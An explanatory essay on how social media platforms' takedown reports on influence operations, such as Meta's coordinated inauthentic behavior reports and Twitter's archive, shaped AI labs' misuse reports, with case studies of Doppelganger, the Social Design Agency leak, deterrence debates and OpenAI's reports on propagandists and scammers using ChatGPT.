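# How social media platforms' takedown reports shaped AI labs' reports on misuse

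## How platforms came to publish what they removed

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Social media companies remove these operations from their services, and since 2017 several have also published takedown reports on what they removed. These reports describe the fake accounts, the audience they aimed at and, when the company is confident enough, who ran them. Identifying who ran them is called attribution, and it may name a country, a company, an agency or a person. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing misuse reports, which describe people it has caught using its AI models for harm. Other AI companies report misuse too. Most of the evidence on whether such publicity discourages operators or teaches them comes from the experience of the platforms, which began publishing seven years before OpenAI.

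### From scattered disclosures to a routine

The practice grew out of the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a "troll factory" in St Petersburg, had run fake personas on Facebook, Twitter and other services, and the companies generally had neither a policy against such operations nor a team in charge of stopping them. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) describes how pressure from Congress and the press then led to gradual disclosure of the facts. In April 2017 Facebook's security team published a white paper that said only that its data did "not contradict" US intelligence's attribution to Russia. In September Facebook gave figures for accounts and advertising. Twitter checked about 450 accounts that Facebook had shared and found that 22 had counterparts on its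 own service.

By the end of 2018, Facebook, Twitter, Google and Reddit had all turned these one-off statements into standing policies, but the policies differed. François and douek compared the four policies as of 2021.

| Platform | Its own term | Rhythm | What it published | Campaigns disclosed by 31 August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Monthly | Short descriptions, counts of accounts and Pages, some sample posts | 157 |
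| Twitter | Information operations | Irregular | The accounts and their posts, in a public archive | 38 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | Quarterly | A sentence or two on each campaign, no sample posts | 65 |
| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | Quarterly | A few highlights, usually with usernames where it disclosed a campaign | 3 |

A takedown report follows an investigation, which starts from the platform's own monitoring or from a tip, sometimes from another platform, a journalist, a researcher or a government. Investigators trace the connected accounts until they think they have found the whole network. Meta (called Facebook until 2021) then removes all the accounts at once, because it believes that removing them piecemeal makes it easier for the operators to come back. It sometimes shows the material to outside analysts before removing it, and they publish their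 own report alongside the company's announcement.

### What Meta counts, and what an entry contains

Facebook introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) in July 2018. Under Meta's current definition, a network engages in CIB when the people behind it work together to "manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" and build the effort around fake accounts. The company judges the network's behavior, regardless of what the accounts post or whether they target foreigners or compatriots. *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, in Columbia Journalism Review, relays the company's explanation that content is an unreliable signal because operators recycle real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share memes that operators made.

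Fake accounts alone do not establish coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), because spammers use them too. In October 2020, Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, distinguished CIB from ordinary "inauthentic behavior" in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*. CIB usually hides who is behind an operation in order to manipulate public debate, while inauthentic behavior mainly tries to push content to more people, often for money. Gleicher acknowledged gray areas and presented the report as the start of regular disclosure about them. François and douek noted that a second report had still not appeared a year later.

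An entry in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), which covers the last quarter of 2024, shows the format at its most developed. The report describes three new networks and gives an update on Doppelganger, a Russian operation that cloned news sites. The entry covers one of the new networks, which operated from Benin and posed as French. Meta removed 16 Facebook accounts and six Pages, on which the operators criticized President Macron and NATO, praised Marine Le Pen and called for less support for Ukraine. They also used one Page to advertise a website that imitated Kamala Harris's campaign site and misstated her positions. About 18,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators had spent about $1,300 on advertisements.

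Meta's investigators found links to Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin, and judged that it was probably working for a client they could not identify. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. An appendix lists threat indicators, the technical traces that let others find the same operation elsewhere. Those for the Benin network include a web domain and an account on X (formerly Twitter). Meta also wrote that it had stopped the network before it could build an authentic audience. That may well be right, but Meta did not say who the 18,000 followers were, and readers cannot find out from the entry.

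### Twitter's archive

On 17 October 2018, Twitter published more than 10 million tweets and more than 2 million images, videos and other media from 3,841 accounts that it tied to the IRA and 770 that it thought might originate in Iran. The earliest activity dated from 2009. Anyone could download a version that masked some identifying details, but researchers had to apply for the full one.

Twitter was fairly open about its doubts. When it added five more sets in early 2019, it included 418 accounts that behaved like the IRA's and mostly seemed to come from Russia, but that it could not firmly attribute to the agency. It asked researchers to study them. Around the same time it corrected its first release, reattributing 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela on further evidence. An independent researcher had spotted the inconsistency, and a reader of Facebook's summaries could hardly have caught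 such an error.

By December 2021, Twitter had shared 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million tweets. *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2022) combines 28 of these datasets, from 14 countries, with ordinary tweets on similar topics from the same period. The ordinary tweets give researchers a baseline for telling propaganda from normal conversation.

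Twitter also announced in the December 2021 post that it would in future give the fuller data to a consortium of researchers and "key insights" to the public. The consortium started as a pilot in early 2022, opened to applications in September and had accepted about 50 researchers when Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October. Dang (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law*, that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the program then left. At least a dozen datasets that they had been preparing were still unreleased, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a member of the consortium, heard nothing after mid-November. Twitter never formally closed the program, but a remaining employee told a former colleague that the company no longer had the staff to run it.

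### The outside analysts

Three organizations wrote much of the independent analysis. Graphika is a company that maps online networks. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Stanford Internet Observatory was a university group led by Alex Stamos, who had been Facebook's chief security officer in 2017 and 2018. These groups could follow an operation onto other platforms and judge its effect without a corporate interest in the answer, but they depended on the platforms for early access.

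DFRLab had a short preview of Twitter's first archive. In its *#TrollTracker* analysis, it described the IRA as a largely domestic operation that later turned outward. The IRA's accounts posted far more in Russian than in English, above all in late 2014 and early 2015, during the fighting in Ukraine. In English they often argued both sides of a dispute. After one mass shooting, one account blamed people and another blamed guns, under the same hashtags. DFRLab also concluded that neither the Russian nor the Iranian accounts seemed to have had much influence on public debate outside the United States, a useful correction to press coverage at the time, which tended to assume the opposite.

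The clearest example of what outside researchers could learn from shared data was an operation linked to the United States, the platforms' home country. In August 2022 Graphika and the Stanford observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed and then shared with them. Over about five years, fake personas had promoted pro-Western narratives to audiences in the Middle East and Central Asia, and most of their posts had drawn almost no response. Dang counts the study among at least three papers that Stanford researchers wrote with the consortium's data. Meta published its own account in November 2022, linking the accounts on its services to people associated with the US military. In the three months before that, the public record of the operation came mainly from outside researchers.

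The analysts and the platforms' investigators also came to share a vocabulary, which OpenAI later took up. Three tools matter most:

- The ABC framework, which Camille François proposed in 2019, separates an operation's actor, behavior and content. In the Benin case the actor is Digited Consulting, the behavior is the use of fake accounts behind disguised internet addresses, and the content is the criticism of Macron and NATO.
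- The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 while he was at Graphika, runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. An operation that posts on several platforms but reaches no real communities is in Category 2. One that provokes a policy response or calls for violence is in Category 6.
- The Online Operations Kill Chain divides an operation into ten phases, from acquiring assets such as email addresses and accounts to surviving removal. Meta sorts its threat indicators by it.

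*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023), written at Meta, introduced the last of these. It gives the hypothetical example of an operation that registers accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them computer-generated faces and then spams links to state media. Investigators who notice only the spam find the accounts after they have started posting. If they look for the combination of email provider and generated face, they may catch the next accounts before they post anything. A company that shares the pattern lets others search for it too. The framework works for scams and hacking as well as propaganda. It covers only what investigators can observe or show with high confidence, so it leaves out guesses about an operation's strategic purpose.

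### What outsiders could not check

A common vocabulary left open who decides what belongs in a report. In a Slate article of July 2020, which the Berkman Klein Center quoted in *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), douek argued that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that defining them involves a value judgment. Political campaigns coordinate their supporters, and most people who post want an algorithm to promote their posts. She and François later examined what this meant for the reports. Facebook said that its monthly reports covered every CIB network it had removed, but outsiders had "no way of verifying" this. If a team classed a network as CIB, the company published a description and sometimes data, but if the team classed the same network as spam, the accounts appeared only in an aggregate figure. A company could therefore use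 the CIB label too rarely, to avoid scrutiny, or too often, to look vigilant, so a rising number of takedowns did not show that there were more operations.

Platforms did not all disclose the same operations. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, appeared in Google's bulletins and Twitter's archive but, as of 2021, not in Facebook's CIB reports, and Facebook did not explain why. Facebook did disclose American networks with ties to the political operative Roger Stone and to the conservative group Turning Point USA. Both had spread to other platforms, but neither appeared in Twitter's archive or Google's bulletins. Twitter's archive included only operations that the company could tie to a state, which explains their absence there.

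Governments also had a stake in the classification. In December 2020, according to Meta's list of its reports, Facebook announced the removal of rival networks from France and Russia. It linked the French network, which targeted Mali and the Central African Republic, to people associated with the French military. François and douek cite a Politico report that French officials had meanwhile been emailing Facebook evidence about Russian activity in Africa. Platforms don't include such informal tips in their separate reports counting legal demands from governments.

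Sharing data partly answered the objection. Outsiders who had the account data could dispute an attribution, as the Venezuelan correction shows, or question an operation's importance, as DFRLab did. But the companies chose which analysts got early access and did not explain how they chose them. They also withheld many of the technical signals behind their attributions, partly for privacy reasons. Above all, no dataset contains the operations that a company missed, filed under another rule or decided not to publish. When François and douek finished their article in October 2021, Twitter had added nothing to its archive for about eight months, although its investigators were still working.

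### The practice in 2026

The analysts' side has shrunk since then. In June 2024, Platformer reported in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* that Stamos had left the previous November, Stanford had not renewed research director Renée DiResta's contract, and the group would do no more research on elections. Conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they colluded with the government to censor speech, and a Republican-led House committee had subpoenaed documents. The defense cost the university millions of dollars. Stanford disputed that it was dismantling the observatory and said that its work, including on child safety, would continue under new leadership. In September 2025, a Tech Impact and Policy Center with a broader scope replaced the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, which had housed the observatory.

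Meta still publishes these reports, but less often. It issued monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior from March 2020 and had moved to quarterly ones by 2022. The last quarterly report came out in May 2025, and the next two, in December 2025 and March 2026, were "semiannual". The reports also cover a wider range of subjects. In Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), influence operations come fourth, after scams, drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people.

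The CIB entries have kept much of their detail, but they now take much longer to appear. Meta attributed one network to the public relations wing of the Pakistani military, posted threat indicators in a public repository and gave vetted researchers access to removed posts through a secure archive. It also said that CIB is the only area where it aims to report comprehensively. The March 2026 report covers only networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025, so an operation removed in early October went about five months without a public description. The monthly reports of 2020 and 2021 took only weeks. Other companies may have received the details privately before the report came out, but independent researchers without such a channel had to wait for it, and by then the operators could have changed their domains and accounts.

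## What operators did after they were named

Companies that publish takedown reports expect publicity to achieve more than removal alone. Meta describes its reports as a way to inform others about threats and to "impose accountability" on the people behind them. On this view, exposure deters operators because they have to rebuild under new names, people in the target country are on their guard, and other platforms, newspapers and governments know what to look for.

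Critics reply that exposure can help the operators. Some worry that operators learn from a detailed report what gave them away and make their next network harder to find. If so, their methods should change after publication in ways that match what the report revealed. Others think the reports advertise the operators, because a contractor can show its client the headlines as proof that the work matters. The evidence for that should be in what operators tell the people who pay them.

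Neither side can easily test its claim, because platforms usually remove the accounts around the time they publish their reports. Operators can tell from the removal alone that they have been caught. If they then change their methods, they may be reacting to the report, the removal or both.

### Three operations that carried on

In *Exposure, Enforcement, and Then What?* (2021), Riddell, Graf and Foster, three analysts at the security company Mandiant, then part of FireEye, studied what operators do after they are exposed. They followed three operations that officials or journalists had publicly tied to Iran or Russia. They borrowed the term "persistence mechanisms" from hacking research, where it means the steps intruders take to stay inside a network after its owner tries to remove them.

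The people behind Enemies of the People changed the most. In December 2020 they published personal details of US officials and others who had helped run that year's presidential election. The FBI attributed the campaign to Iranian hackers, and the websites and accounts came down. In January 2021 a new site appeared, openly presented as a revival of the old one. On its home page the operators rejected the FBI's attribution and called themselves "American patriots". They also asked for bitcoin donations, possibly to seem motivated by money. Their new social media accounts posed as unrelated individuals instead of carrying the campaign's name as the old ones had, and they no longer hosted the site under an ordinary domain name.

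News Front, a pro-Russian outlet in Crimea, had more to protect because it had published in several languages since 2014. In May 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed a network of accounts, Pages and groups that it linked to News Front and a similar site. Other platforms also removed accounts and probably blocked links to the outlet's websites. Copies of its sites then appeared at new addresses that did not mention its name. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, found eight, and Mandiant found nine more in March 2021. Some of the people who spread the links were News Front employees, which suggests that the outlet itself was responsible for the copies.

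The operators of the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC), a fake right-wing news site, hardly reacted. On 1 October 2020, Reuters and Graphika reported the FBI's view that people associated with the Internet Research Agency ran the site. Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn had reportedly already removed its accounts, while Gab and Parler left its accounts up. Over the next two weeks the site published more than 30 further articles. On Gab and Parler, the operators changed some profile photos and deleted most mentions of NAEBC from their personas' biographies, but otherwise carried on. Mandiant saw no attempt to return to the platforms that had removed the site's accounts.

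The NAEBC case comes closest to separating the effects of publicity from those of enforcement. Gab and Parler did not remove the operators' accounts, and the operators made only cosmetic changes there, even though anyone on those platforms could have read the Reuters story. News Front also seems to have copied its sites more in response to blocked links than to anything in a report. But NAEBC's operators may have stayed on Gab and Parler simply because they had found the right-wing audience they wanted.

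The analysts chose only operators who had persisted, so these three cases cannot show how often exposure stops operators. Riddell and colleagues note that others "immediately close up shop", but do not count them. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a list of every operation exposed in a given period and a record of what each operator did next. They would also have to distinguish operators who quit from those who hid better, and they would still miss anyone who never started for fear of exposure. The paper does establish that naming a state-backed operator can fail to stop it.

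### Doppelganger under pressure

The record on Doppelganger is longer, because defenders have exposed it repeatedly since 2022 and it is still running. In late 2022, Meta named two Russian companies behind it, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura. The European Union sanctioned both in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024.

In its report on the first quarter of 2024, Meta claimed that its defenses were making the operation cruder, with less convincing imitations of news sites' addresses, for example. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) compared this claim with more than 8,000 Doppelganger advertisements that ran on Facebook between August 2023 and October 2024. The researchers estimated that the SDA spent about $78,000 on the advertisements they found from the last quarter of 2023, and about $87,000 on those from the first quarter of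 2024. The estimates cover only France, Germany, Italy and Poland, and assume that prices had not changed since the SDA took the screenshots the researchers used to calculate them. Meta may have been right about the quality, but its blocking had not made the operators give up.

Meta wrote in its August 2026 report that by late 2024 Doppelganger was producing large numbers of poor-quality advertisements, with a few words over an image and no link to any website, and that it built no following. In late January 2026 the activity on Meta's platforms suddenly stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, which it had also targeted before.

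Meanwhile the organizations behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns with different methods. The SDA ran brands that imitated local news for readers in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019, promoted a pro-Russian party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, likewise distinguishes several SDA operations with different tactics and channels.

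Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and that steady pressure lowers the quality of what operators produce. Its cases support the claim about displacement better than the claim about quality. The network aimed at Armenia had about 9,600 followers on its Pages and 10,400 on Instagram, and its operators made AI-generated videos of invented people who matched their profile photos. That is more careful work than the advertisements of late 2024. Meta does not explain the pause in January, and the Hungarian election could explain the change of target without any pressure from defenders. Meta also does not separate the effect of publishing from that of blocking.

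In May 2024, Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024) of EU DisinfoLab reached a conclusion similar to Meta's. They reviewed two years of measures against Doppelganger and judged that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" it. Takedowns and sanctions had slowed the operators but had not stopped or deterred them. Some measures had even led them to create new sites and disguises faster. Each exposure also required staff time and legal fees and sometimes put the defenders at risk, while the operators seemed to have plenty of money.

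The same review suggests that publication let people outside the platforms act on what the investigators had found, even though the operators kept going. Journalists disclosed the operation first, civil society groups followed, and their work led to takedowns and attribution. Reports by Meta and by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, prompted sanctions. Newspapers used arbitration to take over web addresses that imitated theirs, and the reviewers thought working with domain registries was the most effective remedy for impersonation.

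### The Social Design Agency's own files

In 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the SDA's internal files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian outlet Delfi. Bouchaud and colleagues judged the files authentic, partly because metadata tied them to the company and some were still publicly accessible in its online storage. The files offer a rare view of how operators reacted to exposure.

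The staff followed their press coverage closely. By September 2023, according to minutes of their meetings, a monitoring team had begun collecting mentions of Doppelganger in foreign media, and the most important ones were to go into a report showcasing the company's work. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, also examined the files. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, he described a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports about the company. A promotional video for Russia's presidential administration, the SDA's client, mentioned the exposure and the name "Doppelganger" in its first sentence. In some reports, the staff boasted of being exposed before giving any figures for what they had done.

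They also used Meta's statistics. An undated note on how far "Russian propaganda" had penetrated Europe began with Meta's figures for the first half of 2023, which put misinformation on Facebook at 7.4 million posts in France, 7 million in Italy, 6.8 million in Germany and 6.1 million in Spain. Since Meta did not say how much of this came from the SDA, the staff chose one fact-checking organization in each country, reviewed all its posts from January to September, and calculated what share concerned the SDA's material. They declared the project a success in France and Germany and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

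The figures came not from a takedown report but from Meta's report on how it handles false content in general, published under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The note therefore shows that a contractor can use almost any large official number to promote itself, but not that the SDA learned anything from Meta's descriptions of Doppelganger.

The files contain less evidence of such learning than of advertising. Bouchaud and colleagues think the monitoring team probably also watched for findings that revealed the campaign's tactics. This is plausible, but the clearest changes of tactics in the minutes have a different cause. In June 2024 a staff member told colleagues that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, while "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. The team discussed toning down the politics, using more harmless-looking material and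 trying other platforms. The staff believed Facebook had banned political advertising, although Bouchaud and colleagues knew of no such ban in those countries. The staff seem to have been inferring the rules from which advertisements got through.

Meta saw the same behavior. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) recounts examples from Meta's report on the third quarter of 2024, in which operators submitted one variation after another of a blocked advertisement to see what would pass. Meta added that many of the changes it saw on its own platforms did not appear elsewhere on the internet, where the operators kept some of their older methods. The operators changed mainly where someone was blocking them, which suggests that they were reacting to the blocking rather than to reading about themselves. Reports expose the same tactics to every platform, so they would have given the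 operators reason to change everywhere.

This is decent evidence that operators learned mainly from enforcement, but it comes from one contractor and one company. Operators may also learn something from a report and not act on it until a platform forces them to. The leak is incomplete too, and outsiders can't tell how much is missing. Rid suspected that someone had removed information about American victims before passing the files on, so the absence of a memo on Meta's reports proves little. A more careful operator than the SDA might also study Meta's reports more closely.

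### Whether the attention helped

Rid argued from the files that although exposure once tended to end covert operations, it had made Doppelganger stronger. The SDA's posts drew unimpressive engagement, so without the coverage it would presumably have had little to show its most important audience, its client in the Kremlin. Western alarm was something it could present as evidence of impact. In Rid's view this was a real effect, and the people who feared the operation had helped to create it.

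*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a Lund University study of more than 3,000 of the leaked documents, reached a similar view. It found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact. It also concluded that countermeasures had not had the intended effects and that the SDA had exploited them to strengthen its position. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which published the report with the university, welcomed the criticism in a preface but said it did not necessarily agree with the suggestions.

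The files clearly show that the SDA used its notoriety in its marketing. It is harder to establish whether the Kremlin paid more because of it. Rid refused to take the company's claims of influence as proof because its internal reporting was so shallow, and its boasts about press coverage deserve the same caution. A client that wanted to weaken support for Ukraine might have kept paying regardless of the coverage.

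Rid's argument is not equally strong against every kind of publicity. When some critics asked whether he wanted people to stop writing about such operations, he said no. He told Jurecic that too little or too much exposure helps the adversary, so publicity should match the weight of the operation. Some networks deserve attention only from specialists who can act on the details, and only those that pose a serious risk belong in a national newspaper. He also thought that exposure worked better when someone took away the operators' infrastructure at the same time. By these standards, a dry takedown report with a list of threat indicators does fairly well. Publicity becomes a problem when a company or a journalist presents a network with few real readers as a powerful threat.

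Two months after the interview, but not in response to it, Goldstein argued that Meta should expand its reports. Meta has data that outsiders cannot collect, so its attributions are among the strongest available, and they give other investigators new leads. He also suggested that the reports may deter people who think getting caught would hurt their reputation. That limit is sensible, because a politician or a marketing firm with ordinary customers has a reputation to protect, whereas the SDA could present its bad reputation to its client as an achievement. Goldstein offered deterrence only as a possibility and cited no one who had been deterred.

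### Naming as a form of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a paper from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, applies the idea to "foreign information manipulation and interference", the EU's term for much of what platforms call influence operations. Naming an operator shows that defenders can detect its operations and may damage its reputation. Removing accounts makes success less likely and forces the operator to spend money on rebuilding. Sanctions and prosecutions threaten punishment.

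On this account, a takedown report is a rather weak deterrent against a contractor like the SDA, which expects to lose its accounts. Colley cites forensic research that found many of Doppelganger's cloned news sites were basic and unfinished, perhaps because their makers did not expect them to last. He finds little evidence that removals have deterred such operations, and thinks Doppelganger and Spamouflage arguably received more attention than their small audiences warranted.

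Colley still makes a case for disruption because it can limit the spread of material for a time and make operators' work more expensive. When the EU banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its site from search engines fell by 100 percent and visits from social media by 70 percent. RT gradually found ways around the ban, but they took time and money. Colley expects such costs to add up when governments and platforms combine several measures, and he does not think fear of retaliation should rule those measures out. He thinks defenders should not judge their success by how much content they remove, which he compares to the American practice of counting enemy dead in Vietnam, where the numbers looked good but the United States lost the war.

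Colley also explains that the dispute about deterrence is hard to settle because deterrence takes place in the operator's mind, and outsiders can rarely tell why someone decided not to act. The SDA's files do record some of the operators' thinking, but those operators had chosen to carry on. No comparable leak has come from a firm that considered running an influence operation and declined.

Governments do not name every operator they identify. Before the 2016 election, the Obama administration held back in its public response to Russian interference. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that it did so partly because it feared appearing to help one candidate. Such caution may be wise domestically, but it weakens the threat of exposure, because operators cannot assume that a government that catches them will name them. Colley recommends that governments weigh the risk of publicizing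 a weak campaign and consider whether private diplomacy or covert disruption would work better. He also thinks an attribution carries more weight when several countries make it together.

Punishment works best on people within reach of the law. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two RT employees over a scheme that paid Tenet Media, an American company, $10 million to produce videos without disclosing the Russian backing. Tenet shut down, and YouTube closed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. The SDA, which works from Russia for the Russian state, could still use Dutch hosting and Irish advertising services in 2026 despite the sanctions. Colley thinks that sanctions may deter particular people and companies, but that a state with enough money will probably find others to do the work.

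## What AI labs took over and what they left behind

OpenAI published its first report devoted to influence operations on 30 May 2024. The announcement, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), says the company was publishing its findings "as other tech companies do" and credits years of detailed reporting by platforms and independent researchers with making the investigations possible.

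OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covers five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Other investigators had already exposed four of them, and OpenAI relied on their work to identify them. For example, one cluster of ChatGPT accounts translated Russian articles, many of which then appeared on a website that researchers had repeatedly attributed to Doppelganger. OpenAI therefore took over some earlier attributions along with the methods, and would probably have repeated any mistakes in them.

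### The "Bad Grammar" entry

OpenAI organized each case study under the ABC framework's headings, "Actor", "Behavior" and "Content", and rated the operation on the Breakout Scale. None scored higher than 2. OpenAI sorted its threat indicators by the Online Operations Kill Chain, which it described as "also used by Meta".

"Bad Grammar" was the only one of the five operations that nobody had reported before. Under "Actor" in its entry on the operation, OpenAI wrote that it had banned a network of accounts and linked them to unnamed individuals from Russia. The nickname refers to the ungrammatical English that the network kept posting.

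Under "Behavior", OpenAI reconstructed how the operators spammed comments on the messaging app Telegram. They first used OpenAI's models to debug code that was apparently meant to automate posting. They then generated replies to specific Telegram posts, in Russian and English, and posted them from at least a dozen accounts. In English they posed as Americans from both sides of politics. They focused mostly on three channels. One claimed to belong to a conservative American veteran, but Meta had reported in November 2023 that it came from Iran. Because Meta had published that finding, OpenAI could point out that the Russian operators were spamming another country's front.

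The "Content" section covers the war in Ukraine, politics in Moldova and the Baltic states, and American politics. English comments often used the day's news to argue against supporting Ukraine. Sometimes two personas took opposite sides under the same post, much as the Internet Research Agency's accounts had done on Twitter. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024, for which Russia detained four Tajik nationals, new accounts began calling for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

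Very few of the comments received a like or a reply, and OpenAI put the operation in Category 1, the lowest. The operators had also posted some of the model's refusal messages, which revealed that a machine had written their comments. OpenAI also found what looked like private messages to another Telegram user, apparently a cryptocurrency scammer.

Meta's entry on the Benin network gave the number of accounts, Pages and followers, and the amount spent on advertising. The Bad Grammar entry does not give the number of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned, and the other four entries are no more exact and use phrases such as "a small number of accounts". OpenAI was still using vague terms such as "clusters" in 2026. OpenAI must know how many accounts it banned, and without those numbers readers cannot compare the sizes of the cases.

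Some differences arise because AI companies and platforms can see different things. A platform knows who followed a Page and how many people a post reached. OpenAI can see what users asked for, including code, internal reports and requests that its models refused, but it has to search the internet for the results. It acknowledged in the announcement that it doesn't always know how people distribute what they make with its products. For some Spamouflage posts, the only views it could find were those of its own investigators.

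OpenAI also did not adopt Meta's central concept, coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta's rule depends on fake accounts, but a propagandist can use ChatGPT from an ordinary account under a real name. OpenAI's policy instead forbids using its models to deceive people about who wrote something, for instance by attributing a text to a nonexistent organization.

The Kill Chain made the least difference. Only three of the five entries have a table of indicators, and those tables contain seven web domains in total. All seven fall under the same step, acquiring domains, so the ten phases did not help to sort them. The Doppelganger entry has no table, although its text names several of the operation's websites. OpenAI wrote that it had shared more detailed indicators with other companies.

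### Ben Nimmo's route to OpenAI

The resemblance to the platforms' reports owes a lot to Ben Nimmo, the only listed author of the May 2024 report. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with a CNN journalist, outlines his career. Nimmo worked as a journalist in Eastern Europe and taught himself how fake accounts worked. He co-founded DFRLab, became Graphika's first head of investigations, spent three years at Meta, where he led threat intelligence, and joined OpenAI in 2024. He created the Breakout Scale and co-wrote the Kill Chain, and the ABC framework came from Graphika. He also named Spamouflage in 2019, was at Meta when it removed a large part of the network, and later described the operation's use of ChatGPT for OpenAI.

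This continuity made the new reports easy to read alongside the old ones. It also meant that the inventor of the Breakout Scale was scoring cases for a company with an interest in low scores, since OpenAI's main message in May 2024 was that its services had not brought the operations a significantly larger audience. A later correction eases that worry a little, because it showed that OpenAI had scored one case too high, against its own interest. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a Russian operation called "Stop News" a 3, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. The French agency Viginum and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowered the rating to 2. Outsiders could find the error because the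 British websites were public.

OpenAI had contacts in this field before it hired Nimmo. In October 2021 it held a workshop with researchers from Georgetown and Stanford on how propagandists might use language models, and Yoel Roth of Twitter took part. Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta helped write the resulting report, which came out in January 2023. When OpenAI published its first cases the following year, both were among those who asked it for more.

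### The archive that no lab has built

In *Propagandists are using AI too*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) approved of OpenAI putting its assessment of impact first, because exaggerating influence operations can persuade voters that there is a troll behind every post. But they argued that outsiders can learn only so much from a company's own description and should not have to take a powerful company at its word. Twitter and Meta had shared data with researchers, whereas OpenAI had offered only summaries and selected examples. They wanted both reporting and data sharing to become normal across the industry, since misuse of AI is often hard to detect from outside and policymakers considering regulation need to understand it.

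AI labs now report misuse fairly routinely, but they don't routinely share the data behind their reports. As of December 2026, no AI lab is known to have released anything like Twitter's archive, or to have shown a case to independent analysts before publication, as the platforms did with Graphika and DFRLab. The labs do say they share information with other companies and the authorities.

AI labs have good reasons to be cautious about releasing prompts. Twitter could release tweets because the operators had already made them public, whereas a user's prompts are private. Some prompts contain personal details of the people the operators targeted, and other operators could copy prompts that had worked. These reasons don't apply to the texts that operators posted. OpenAI's investigators have already matched many of these texts to public accounts, and the company could give vetted researchers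 a list of the posts without revealing any prompts. The researchers would still have to trust OpenAI that its model had written the posts, but they could check the themes, the audience and the rating themselves.

A case from October 2026 shows how withholding such material can harm readers and researchers. OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. It did not name any of the roughly dozen outlets that ran them, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Readers of those outlets cannot tell which articles to distrust, and researchers cannot check how far the articles spread. OpenAI may have wanted to spare the deceived editors, but it could still have told the outlets privately and published the invented journalists'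 names.

### From "content" to "completions"

OpenAI soon began to change the format it had inherited. By October 2025, its case studies had a section called "Completions" where "Content" used to be. A completion is what a language model returns in response to a prompt. The new heading suits OpenAI's evidence better, because "content" suggests something an audience sees, and some of what ChatGPT writes for scammers never reaches their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and flirtatious messages, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. They also used it to write daily reports, which the victims never saw, estimating how much money they could take from each victim.

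The scam also shows that the reports had come to cover more than influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) already listed scams, spam, child exploitation and malicious cyber activity alongside them. OpenAI's June report of the same title, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), had ten cases, including deceptive employment schemes. Three of the seven cases in the February 2026 report were not influence operations. Two were scams, and in the third, users probably based in China sought information about Americans and drafted emails to US officials.

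The Breakout Scale does not work for fraud, because a scammer who reaches few people may still ruin them. OpenAI had to estimate the harm in the romance case from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

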